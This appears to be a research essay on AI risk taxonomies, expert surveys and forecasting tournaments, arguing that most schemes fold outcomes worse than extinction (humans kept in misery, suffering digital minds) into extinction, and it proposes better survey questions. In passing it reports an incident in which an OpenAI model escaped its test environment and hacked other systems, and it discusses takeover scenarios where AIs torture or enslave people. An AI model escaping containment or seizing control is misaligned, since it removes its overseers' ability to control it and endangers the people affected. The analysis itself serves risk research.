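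Grey and Segerie also call s-risks "a special class of existential risks". MichaelA had listed this as a common mistake, and Althaus and Gloor's happy civilisation with a huge suffering minority is a counterexample. The mistake matters for repairing the scheme, because dividing the existential grade into "extinction" and "s-risk" would leave out that civilisation, and anyone who later added it as an s-risk would group it with the hells.

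Many other AI taxonomies have no lowest category because they sort risks only by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews many of them, with headings such as malicious use, accidents and rogue AI. Chin's own framework has seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it involves one agent or several, but none measures how bad the outcome is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sorts risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

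Taxonomies like these aren't trying to rank futures, so it would be unfair to say they fail the check. This becomes a problem if someone uses one as an outcome scheme and falls back on a standard definition of the worst case. Chin, like Ord, defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, so anyone who takes that as the bottom of the scale will again put extinction and hell in the same category.

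### Schemes that go further down

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, gives the clearest ranking in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). It has seven levels. The top three are strong utopia, weak utopia and "pretty good". The next two are "conscious meh" and "unconscious meh", which are no worse than an empty universe and differ in how much conscious experience they contain. The bottom two are weak dystopia, which is worse than an empty universe, and strong dystopia, which is about as bad as physically possible.

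Soares sorts outcomes by value alone, regardless of whether humans survive. Both test cases count as dystopias, while an AI that kills everyone and makes paperclips counts as an "unconscious meh". The weakness is that nearly everything below zero falls into "weak dystopia". That level includes both a single planet where most lives are slightly worse than nothing and a thousand galaxies of agony just short of the worst possible, so no single value for it would give a sensible answer. Soares also leaves it to others to explain how such worlds would come about.

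The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses three classes of risk: x-risks (existential), s-risks and i-risks. You On AI Field Guide's *Taxonomy of AI Catastrophe*, a second-hand summary, reports that he considers s-risk worse than extinction because the torment is ongoing, and that life-extension technology could make it permanent. If that is accurate, his scheme counts as *present and ranked*, at least for the first test case.

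But the summary defines s-risk as a scenario in which everyone survives to face mass torment. That excludes the second test case, where everyone is dead and the victims are simulations. Grey and Segerie use the term mainly for the suffering of artificial minds. Two forecasters could therefore agree that the chance of an s-risk was 1% and have almost entirely different futures in mind. Question 3 is the one to ask whenever a scheme uses the term.

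*60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstormed list, partly inspired by Tegmark's, of what might happen with or without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans in every area. Readers are asked how likely each future is and which ones we should try to bring about. Unlike Tegmark's list, it includes the worst cases. In "Torturing AI", an AGI takes revenge on everyone who didn't do their utmost to create it sooner by torturing billions of copies of them for the rest of time. In "Enslaving AI", an AGI forces humans to work and kills those who refuse.

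Both entries come under the heading of futures in which we survive but are very different humans. So does "Simulated paradise AI", in which trillions of simulated people live in bliss. The futures in which we die include one where an AI converts humanity and the rest of the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to be as happy as possible. A classical utilitarian might think that was the best future on the list. If readers add up their probabilities under each heading, they will get little more than an estimate of how likely humans are to survive. The entries are listed but not ranked, so readers can repair the list fairly easily by ignoring the headings and giving each entry a value.

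Tobias Baumann's typology of s-risks covers only futures with astronomical suffering. His three types, *incidental*, *agential* and *natural*, are essentially DiGiovanni's three routes. You can use them to fill in the part of the scale that Soares leaves almost blank. However, Baumann sorts by cause, and a suffering minority in a happy galaxy can belong to any of his types, so you would still have to decide which s-risks were worse than extinction.

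The most recent of these schemes, from *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026), covers the widest range of victims. It divides AI-driven suffering into three categories: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Its table includes farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds.

The third category is the useful addition. Leighton and Veldran argue that an AI could faithfully adopt our present values and still spread factory farming, create suffering digital minds or lock in our current indifference to such harms. Many people who draw up outcome schemes treat "aligned" as meaning "good", so a scheme with one row for successful alignment would place these futures among its best outcomes, where most people wouldn't think to look for anything worse than extinction.

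Their table is much less helpful about severity. The misuse category includes workplace surveillance, unemployment and addictive products alongside bioweapons and suffering AI systems. Under misaligned AI, they list killing humans, retaliation, suffering inflicted as a deterrent, and the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life. That elimination would be a terrible act but would leave no suffering afterwards, so the convention used here treats it as extinction or close to it. Several nearby entries in the table could be far worse.

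### Do most schemes stop at extinction?

The table shows where each scheme puts the two test cases.

| Scheme | Humans alive in misery | Humans dead, simulated minds suffering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four classes, in *Existential Risks* | Shriek | Bang | Folded |
| Bostrom's 2013 chart | Hellish severity | Unclear for the simulated minds | Present and ranked, by severity alone |
| Ord | Unrecoverable dystopia | Extinction | Folded |
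| Aaronson and Barak | No place | Paperclipalypse | Absent in the first case, folded in the second |
| Grey and Segerie | Existential risk | Existential risk | Folded on the scale; listed in an optional note |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | "Torturing AI" or "Enslaving AI" | No entry of its own | Listed but not ranked in the first case, folded in the second |
| Soares | Weak or strong dystopia | Weak or strong dystopia | Present and ranked |
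| Yampolskiy, as You On AI Field Guide reports him | S-risk | Probably x-risk | Present and ranked in the first case, folded in the second |
| Baumann | Incidental or agential s-risk | Incidental or agential s-risk | Listed but not ranked |
| Leighton and Veldran | Any of the three categories | Misaligned AI or flawed values | Listed but not ranked |

The first six schemes are general ones, chosen because they are influential or because they describe their categories in enough detail to check. The last four were chosen because they include outcomes worse than extinction, so they aren't evidence of how common such schemes are.

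Of the six general schemes, only Aaronson and Barak's has no place at all for people kept alive in misery, but most lack a separate place for it. Three include it in a broader class in their main scheme, one lists it without ranking it, and Bostrom's 2013 chart has little more than a label for it. You can't learn from any of the six how much worse a hell would be than an empty world.

Six schemes is a small sample, and the choices about where to end each scale weren't independent. Two of the schemes are Bostrom's, and Ord and Bostrom both define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. Grey and Segerie cite both and reproduce a version of the 2013 chart. A larger sample from the same literature would probably contain a lot more folding, because so many people start from the same definition.

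## Why most schemes stop at extinction

A shared definition is only part of the explanation. Leighton and Veldran argue that AI governance overlooks large-scale suffering because society gives too little priority to preventing it. That may be true in general, but it doesn't show whether there was a good reason to leave outcomes worse than extinction out of a particular scheme.

The table lists six more specific reasons. A "stated" reason is one somebody has given in writing, while an "inferred" one only fits what people have written. If a reason justifies a footnote, the author should keep the tier and add a caveat to it.

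| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Losing all potential is the maximum loss | Inferred from published definitions | Nothing; it only explains the habit |
| An indifferent AI would simply kill everyone | Stated | A footnote |
| Nobody can measure suffering in unfamiliar minds | Inferred | A footnote |
| The subject would complicate the argument | Stated | Leaving the tier out of some arguments, but not out of a general scheme |
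| Talk of mass suffering puts people off | Partly stated | Nothing; it only explains the habit |
| The tier might make extinction look welcome | Stated by people who work on s-risks | A footnote |

### Loss of potential

Suppose you start from the usual definition of existential catastrophe, the loss of humanity's potential, and score futures by how much of that potential humanity can still realise. With the invented values from the first section, the scores look like this:

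| Future | Potential left | Value, with extinction at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100% | 100 |
| Captivity | 10% | 10 |
| Extinction | 0% | 0 |
| Huge numbers of minds in permanent misery | 0% | −500 |

A scale that measures how much of humanity's potential remains can't go below zero, so it gives permanent misery the same score as extinction. People who use this scale tend to argue about where to draw the line above zero. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, for example, asks how much of our potential an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord says his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude animals or our successors. But including them only makes the total potential larger, and the amount remaining still can't fall below zero.

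Greaves shows that a very similar definition has no such limit. She considers measuring the loss in expected value. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C its value if some event C happens, and V_X its value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α(V − V_X)

where α is a large fraction, such as 90% or 50%. If V is 50 and α is 90%, an event has to cost more than 45 to count. Extinction costs 50, which is 100% of what humanity stood to lose. Captivity costs 40, so it would count only with a lower α. Permanent misery costs 550, or 1,100%.

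A future of misery can mean losing more than 100% of the value at stake. Greaves's definition doesn't distinguish this from extinction, because both pass the threshold and get the same label. That is fine for her purpose, which is to identify existential catastrophes. She also suggests that the best understanding of "potential" makes the two definitions equivalent in theory. If she's right, even people who prefer to talk about potential have no reason to treat 0% as the minimum.

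### An AI that doesn't care

A misaligned AI like the paperclip maximiser doesn't hate people, so it has no motive to keep them alive and hurt them. Death is therefore the default outcome, and anything worse needs a special explanation.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, concludes that the risks of AI come from indifference, not malevolence. Eden writes that nearly all careful accounts dismiss aggressive malevolence as fantasy, since it would require human traits to appear in a machine for no reason. He also thinks films have damaged the debate. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which Eden considers highly unlikely because a body generates only as much as a potato and costs a lot more to farm. By his account, serious authors stress indifference to distance themselves from plots like these. An author trying to keep that distance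 might well hesitate to list an outcome in which AIs torture people.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI would torture people out of spite, but indifference can also produce suffering. In *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post from October 2025, the economist James Miller compares a misaligned AI to factory farming, which causes terrible suffering without malice. Farmers keep chickens alive because they want something from them. The potato comparison shows only that an AI wouldn't want our electricity. The AI might still want our labour, or hostages to use against somebody who cares about us. The argument also doesn't apply to humans who use AI to hurt other humans, or to AIs that adopt values as flawed as ours.

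Some people argue that suffering minds make up as small a share of the possible outcomes as happy ones, and so are about as unlikely to arise by accident. This argument is about probability, so an author who accepts it should include a tier for outcomes worse than extinction, give it a low probability, and explain why in a footnote. Without the tier, readers who disagree have nowhere to put a higher number.

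### Minds that nobody can check

Authors who want clean categories have a reason to stop at extinction. Whether humans still exist is a yes-or-no question, but DiGiovanni notes that it is controversial whether digital minds can suffer at all. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an EA Forum post, describes a related problem for people who work on s-risks, which is that their goal is nebulous and never finished. Most people find it easier to stay motivated by something they can measure and complete, so the post recommends working on proxies instead, such as safeguards against sadistic leaders.

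But extinction is harder to define than it looks. Greaves first defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, but soon drops this definition, partly because the AIs or posthumans who replaced us might have everything that makes humans matter. Her improved version is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". To apply it after an AI takeover, you would have to know whether the AIs were sentient, which is the same problem that made suffering hard to measure. You can avoid this problem by considering only humans, but then a universe of happy successors and an empty universe both count as extinction.

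Schemes already include other outcomes that would be hard to verify. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes, rationally, that the resistance will win. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia depends on this kind of permanence and is still useful.

One of the two test cases, in which an AI keeps billions of humans alive in misery, doesn't need a theory of consciousness, because we would have no more trouble recognising their suffering than we do now. It is harder to tell whether simulated minds can suffer, so a scheme should have a footnote on which minds it counts and how confident its author is that they can suffer.

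### Keeping an argument simple

Greaves acknowledges that some people don't think early extinction would be enormously bad, because they give strong priority to reducing suffering or because of what humans do to other species. "For simplicity", she assumes that it would be. Her formula depends on this assumption. Suppose the future were already so grim that V was −20, with V_X still at 0. With α at 90%, an event would count as an existential catastrophe if it lowered the future's value by more than −18. An event that changed nothing would lower it by 0, and so would count. Greaves says that anyone who rejects her assumption needs a different benchmark.

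This is a fair way to write a paper about definitions. The tier also makes no difference to some practical questions. In an expected-value comparison, you can ignore any outcome that is equally likely under every option, because it adds the same amount to each total. Someone choosing between two telescopes that reduce asteroid risk equally but differ in price can ignore AI outcomes worse than extinction.

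The same simplified scheme can mislead people when they use it for a choice that does affect the tier. For example, the invented plan in the first section looked like a gain until the misery had its own row. Authors can't know how others will use a general-purpose scheme, so they should include the tier.

Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asks authors to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity avoids early extinction. He warns against simplifications that suggest a future without extinction would be "free from astronomical harms". Bostrom and Ord, two leading writers on extinction risk, endorsed the guidelines. But an author can follow this advice by adding one sentence to the text, without changing the scheme. The scheme in Ord's book, published in 2020, still places hellish futures within broader classes.

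### What persuades people

Authors may also leave out mass suffering because it sounds bizarre or repellent. Beckstead comes close to saying so when he recommends discussing ways to prevent astronomical harms, but only with audiences that might be receptive, such as advanced ones especially open to unusual ideas.

Miller takes the opposite view. He claims that extinction warnings have failed to slow the race to superintelligence because powerful people have got used to similar warnings about nuclear war and climate change. He thinks pain gets people's attention in a way that death cannot, so people should ask AI leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their "P(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. His main historical evidence is the fear of hell, which led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries and to risk their lives on crusades.

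His best arguments are about incentives. A leader might see an AI that can kill everyone as a weapon, and want to get it before a rival does. It is harder to feel that way about an AI that would rule humanity and keep people in pain, perhaps including the leader's own children. An ageing leader might also gamble on rapid AI progress in the hope of living forever. If the worst outcome is death, he has little to lose, since he expects to die soon anyway. The risk of lasting torment would give him a reason to slow down.

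Miller also thinks that a focus on suffering would help regulators, because they could act on behaviour they can observe instead of arguing about uncertain probabilities of extinction. If a system makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates emotions to keep control, he would treat that as a failure in its own right.

One commenter on the post doubted that the reason warnings fail is that the death of your whole family doesn't sound bad enough. The commenter added that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell would make them easier to dismiss as religion. Miller answered that the audience has to include the Trump administration, where a connection to religion might help. He accepts that s-risks are less likely than extinction.

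The available opinion research mostly supports the commenter. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the minority of Americans who rejected it. Many of them thought other threats were more imminent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Describing an outcome worse than extinction would not answer either objection.

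Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in July and August 2026 suggest the same thing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants rated messages about AI risk as they heard them. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then took catastrophic risks much more seriously. The incident made the danger more believable without making it more severe, though it may not fully explain the change, because the firm also altered other parts of the script.

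Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give Miller a little more support. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. The messages were drawn at random from a pool of 18 covering six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs and children did well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. One of their explanations is that people become defensive when reminded of death. A message about living in misery might avoid that reaction. But they also argue that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, and a simulated hell is at least as far from people's experience as extinction.

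Extinction messages can also work better than Miller suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after it, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. However, these people had chosen to attend, and people who change their estimate may not act differently.

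The studies by Engagious and by Trippenbach and colleagues don't test Miller's claim directly, because neither includes lasting suffering among its themes. It would be easy to add as a seventh theme, but Miller is concerned with leaders, who may not react like the public. I'm sceptical of the comparison with hell. Medieval nobles already believed in hell, and the Church offered each of them something to do about it, such as paying for a cathedral. A government minister today would need convincing that the danger exists, and couldn't gain safety through a similar payment.

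Even if Miller is completely wrong, campaigners should at most leave suffering out of their leaflets. People use an outcome scheme to compare futures, and sounding strange doesn't make a future more or less likely.

### The fear of making extinction look welcome

If some futures are worse than extinction, a reader might conclude that somebody ought to bring extinction about. In 2019 two organisations that work to reduce suffering, the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, wrote guidelines to help prevent this. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, worry about people who hold three beliefs at once:

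- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, even against common-sense ethics and the wishes of most other people.
- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism, the movement the guidelines are for, so Vollmer and colleagues don't want to discourage it in general. They focus on arguing against unilateral action and not spreading pessimism about the future. They recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They also recommend putting vivid descriptions of suffering in context, because such descriptions might lead to rash decisions and distort people's sense of how likely these outcomes are. When cooperation and honesty conflict, they put honesty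 first.

I think the worry is reasonable. Violence to prevent suffering would be wrong, and Vollmer and colleagues argue that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and lead to more suffering. But adding a tier below extinction doesn't commit anyone to the three beliefs. It means accepting that some futures are worse than nothing, and someone can accept this and still expect the future as a whole to be excellent. According to the guidelines, most researchers who focus on reducing suffering do expect the long-term future to be very positive.

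Leaving the tier out is also a poor safeguard, because readers can work out for themselves that some fates are worse than death, and they will then have to think about it without the counterarguments. A footnote giving those counterarguments would do more good.

Leaving out outcomes worse than extinction also hides options that people with different values could agree on. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery with some terrible outcomes. People may disagree about whether to buy more tickets, but nearly everyone would want to improve the ones we already have. A plan that turned a future of mass torment into a merely dull one would be such an improvement, but it would not count as one in a scheme that classes both futures as dystopia.

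## Reading surveys and forecasts that fold suffering into extinction or leave it out

Most published estimates of AI risk come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose questions have the same gaps as the schemes. Some questions combine mass misery and extinction in a single answer. Others measure catastrophe by counting deaths, so a future in which billions of people live on in torment would not count as one.

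A forecast that folds suffering into extinction at least gives an upper limit on the probability of suffering. If a forecaster puts 10% on a category that includes both extinction and permanent misery, her probability of permanent misery can be at most 10%. But if she puts 10% on extinction alone, her probability of people living in permanent misery could be anything from 0% to 90%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

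AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. For one question, they had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

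The worst of the five categories was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The others were "On balance bad", "More or less neutral", "On balance good" and "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)". Respondents gave the worst category a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

Extinction is only an example of what belongs in the worst category, so that category must also cover anything worse than extinction, including both earlier test cases: the living people in misery and the suffering simulations.

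The question also leaves out some outcomes because it covers only the impact on humanity. If humans flourished while trillions of digital minds suffered, a respondent who followed the wording could rate that future "Extremely good".

The middle box, "more or less neutral", can also mislead people. They would naturally take it to mean that the machines leave humanity about as well off as it would have been without them, which is a very different baseline from the zero point. A future could be "on balance bad" by this standard and still be far better than extinction, so you can't turn the five boxes into values by scoring them from −2 to +2.

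Grace and colleagues also gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances in general, another about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. These questions also put suffering in the same category as extinction, since an AI that held billions of people in misery would have disempowered them.

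Grace and colleagues note that these answers are close to those for the "extremely bad" box, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind may have involved extinction or disempowerment. That may be right, but it doesn't show that few people were thinking of outcomes worse than extinction, because permanent torment under an AI would count as both extremely bad and disempowerment.

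You can't estimate the missing outcomes by subtraction either. The "extremely bad" category should be at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, so its mean should be at least as high. But its mean was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents for the general extinction question, so subtracting the second from the first gives −7.2%.

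AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 answers across all three versions of the question, 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%.

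Portfolio warns that these are not probabilities of extinction alone. The warning also applies to the trend, because the median would have risen whether researchers had become more worried that AI will kill everyone or more worried that people will live on without any power.

The table shows how five futures would count in the AI Impacts questions and in a tournament discussed below.

| Future | Five-box question | Extinction or disempowerment | Tournament that counts deaths |
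|---|---|---|---|
| Humans extinct, nothing follows | Extremely bad | Yes | Extinction |
| Humans extinct, simulated minds suffer | Extremely bad | Yes | Extinction |
| Billions of people alive in misery | Extremely bad | Yes | Neither extinction nor catastrophe, if few die |
| Humans kept as contented pets | Depends on the respondent | Probably yes | Neither, if few die |
| Humans flourish, digital minds suffer | Possibly extremely good | No | Neither |

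### From "extinction or similar" to "extinction"

The wording often gets narrower when people repeat a survey figure. AI Impacts' short summary of the 2023 survey refers to "human extinction or similar", which Gizmodo reported as *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Anyone who takes the headline literally will put 5% in the extinction row of a scheme, and may then add a separate probability for permanent disempowerment, which the 5% already includes.

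The term "p(doom)", which informally means someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, needs the same care. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but also describes it as a common way to talk about existential risk, which is a broader category. Two people may both give a p(doom) of 10% even though only one of them counts a permanent dictatorship as doom.

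Some recent figures are clearly about extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives two more estimates from a series of video interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts it at about half. These estimates leave out outcomes in which people survive in torment. It would be wrong to assign part of Hubinger's figure to those outcomes, but reasonable to do so with the 10% from the AI Impacts survey.

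Readers can also mistake a percentage of respondents for a probability. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term impact. That is about ten people, and it doesn't mean the group gave such an impact a 9.7% chance. A separate question did ask for probabilities, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. The terms "negative" and "catastrophe" don't distinguish extinction from worse outcomes.

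Asking new respondents a question that folds suffering into extinction doesn't separate the two. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 language models from 33 developers were asked the AI Impacts question. We learn no more from the models' answers than from the researchers' about what share of the 10% is for outcomes worse than extinction. The models' answers are also weak independent evidence, since the models may well have learned from text about the earlier surveys.

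A prediction market can have the same problem. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) lets people bet on whether the median for the worst of the five boxes will exceed 5% in the 2024 survey. In 2026 its price implied a 69% chance. Betting on the survey avoids the problem that nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. But the market predicts researchers' answers for a box that combines extinction with other extremely bad outcomes, so its price is even weaker evidence than the survey about the outcomes themselves.

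### Forecasts that count the dead

Forecasting tournaments need questions that a judge can settle, and deaths are easier to count than suffering. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities that different groups in the tournament gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100:

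- 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests
- 3% among AI experts
- 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks
- 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general

These figures leave out most futures in which the victims stay alive. If by 2100 an AI had taken over without much killing and was holding 8 billion people in lasting agony, the population would be far above 5,000 and too few people would have died to count as a catastrophe. A judge would have to resolve both questions as "no", and someone who had forecast a flourishing future would get the same score as someone who had forecast mass suffering.

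If the AI first killed 90% of people and then tortured the remaining 800 million, the outcome would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definitions. So would a pandemic that killed 15% of people, even if everyone else recovered. If only 4,000 people were left to torture, the outcome would count as extinction. The same treatment of the survivors could therefore count as no catastrophe, a catastrophe or extinction, depending on how many other people died.

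The institute still uses a death threshold. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That definition is sensible for planning emergency medical care, but anyone choosing between futures after superintelligence also needs to know how the survivors are living.

The institute's earlier study of why people disagree about AI risk is a partial exception, because its questions also covered collapses in human wellbeing. Such a question would include the case of the 8 billion people in agony. However, wellbeing can fall a long way before the average life is worse than no life, so the answers would still group futures that bad with less severe ones. A measure of human wellbeing also leaves out animals and digital minds.

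Other studies set the threshold for catastrophe so low that they group extinction with much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a third criterion, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody did anything unusual to reduce them.

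An AI that kept everyone alive in misery would presumably meet the criterion about democracy, so the study counts that future, but in the same category as a very expensive cyberattack. The 10% figures help in deciding which risks need attention this decade, but they are almost useless for estimating the likelihood of anything worse than extinction.

### One headline figure, three expected values

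How much it matters that surveys fold suffering into extinction depends on two numbers they don't report. The first is the share of the "extremely bad" probability that belongs to outcomes worse than extinction. The second is the severity ratio, *k*, which is the badness of such an outcome divided by the goodness of a good future.

Suppose a survey puts 10% on "extremely bad" and, for simplicity, 90% on a good future worth 100. Extinction is worth 0 and, with *k* = 10, an outcome worse than extinction is worth −1,000.

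| Share of the 10% that is below extinction | Chance of extinction | Chance of something worse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 90 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90 − 1 = 89 |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 90 − 10 = 80 |

All three rows produce the same headline, "10% chance of an extremely bad outcome". A 1% share hardly changes the expected value, but a 10% share doubles the loss compared with a guaranteed good future, from 10 points to 20. In general, treating everything in the box as extinction misses half the loss when the share is 1/*k*, and more than half when it is larger. At *k* = 1,000, the share needed to miss half the loss is 0.1%.

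The headline probability can also fall while the expected value gets worse. Suppose a safety measure cuts the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from 10% to 8%, but raises the share of those outcomes that are worse than extinction from 1% to 10%. The chance of the good future is then 92%, and the chance of something worse than extinction is 0.8%. The expected value falls from 89 to 92 − 8 = 84, even though a survey would show the risk falling by a fifth. The measure would be an improvement only if the share stayed below 3.75%.

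Someone who has to use a figure that folds suffering into extinction can at least copy its full wording into the scheme and write down what share of it they assume is suffering. Entering the whole 10% as extinction assumes a share of 0%. It is better to repeat the calculation with several shares and find the one at which the decision changes.

### The case for broad boxes

There is good reason to be cautious about asking researchers for finer distinctions. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack forecasting skills. Knowing how to train a neural network is little help in judging whether digital minds could suffer, or whether a superintelligence would have any reason to hurt them.

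The existing answers are also noisy. A catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI-caused catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused catastrophes in general. But in 2023 the median answer was 10% in the group asked the narrower question and 5% in the group asked the broader one. Questions about timing can be even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, highlights a 69-year gap between researchers' median dates for two similar milestones: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and machines that can do every job.

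Researchers disagree widely about the broad category too. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that, in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. With that much disagreement about the total, asking whether 0.01% or 0.1% of futures are worse than extinction might just collect random small numbers.

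AI Impacts makes a more positive case in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where it concludes that the result is robust. Every respondent who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and all four questions got medians of 5% or 10%. The result is fairly robust for the broad category, despite the odd answers about loss of control. But all four wordings group suffering with extinction, so their agreement doesn't show how likely respondents thought each was.

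Changing the questions has drawbacks too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions were identical to those from 2016 and 2022, which makes it possible to compare answers over time. Extra questions also make the survey longer, and only about a tenth of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded.

These are good reasons to keep the old questions but much weaker reasons not to add new ones. If respondents can't estimate what share of the probability falls on outcomes worse than extinction, their answers to a question about it will be wildly scattered, and users will know not to rely on any single number. When a survey folds those outcomes into extinction, users can't see that respondents don't know the share, and most will treat it as zero without noticing.

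Surveyors can also avoid asking for tiny probabilities directly, since most people have little sense of the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%. They can ask two easier questions: how likely an AI takeover is, and how likely it is that life after a takeover would be worse than not existing. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability of a takeover with that result.

Splitting a category can itself distort the answers, because people tend to rate an event as more probable when a question lists its parts. Adding outcomes worse than extinction is unlikely to reassure critics who already suspect the surveys of exaggeration. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for example, objected to the way AI Impacts framed its extinction question. The surveyors could give a random half of the respondents the new questions after the old ones, then compare the old and new totals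 to see how much the extra detail raised the estimates.

### A better set of questions

The new questions have to give respondents a zero point, count minds other than human ones, and ask about misery in every kind of future, including those where humans stay in control. They could begin with a short instruction:

*Imagine that everyone painlessly ceases to exist in the near future and no minds come after them. Call this the empty world. When you compare a future with the empty world, count every being that can fare well or badly, including animals and digital minds.*

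The questions would then be:

1. How likely is each of these by 2200, with probabilities adding to 100%? (a) AI has caused human extinction. (b) Humans are alive, but AI has permanently taken control from them. (c) Neither.
2. For each of (a), (b) and (c): if it happens, how likely is it that the future as a whole will be worse than the empty world?
3. How likely is it that the future will be better than the empty world but still contain more suffering than all of Earth's history so far?
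4. How likely is it that some digital minds will be able to suffer?
5. How much happiness does it take to outweigh a given amount of extreme suffering: an equal amount, a larger amount, or is no amount enough?

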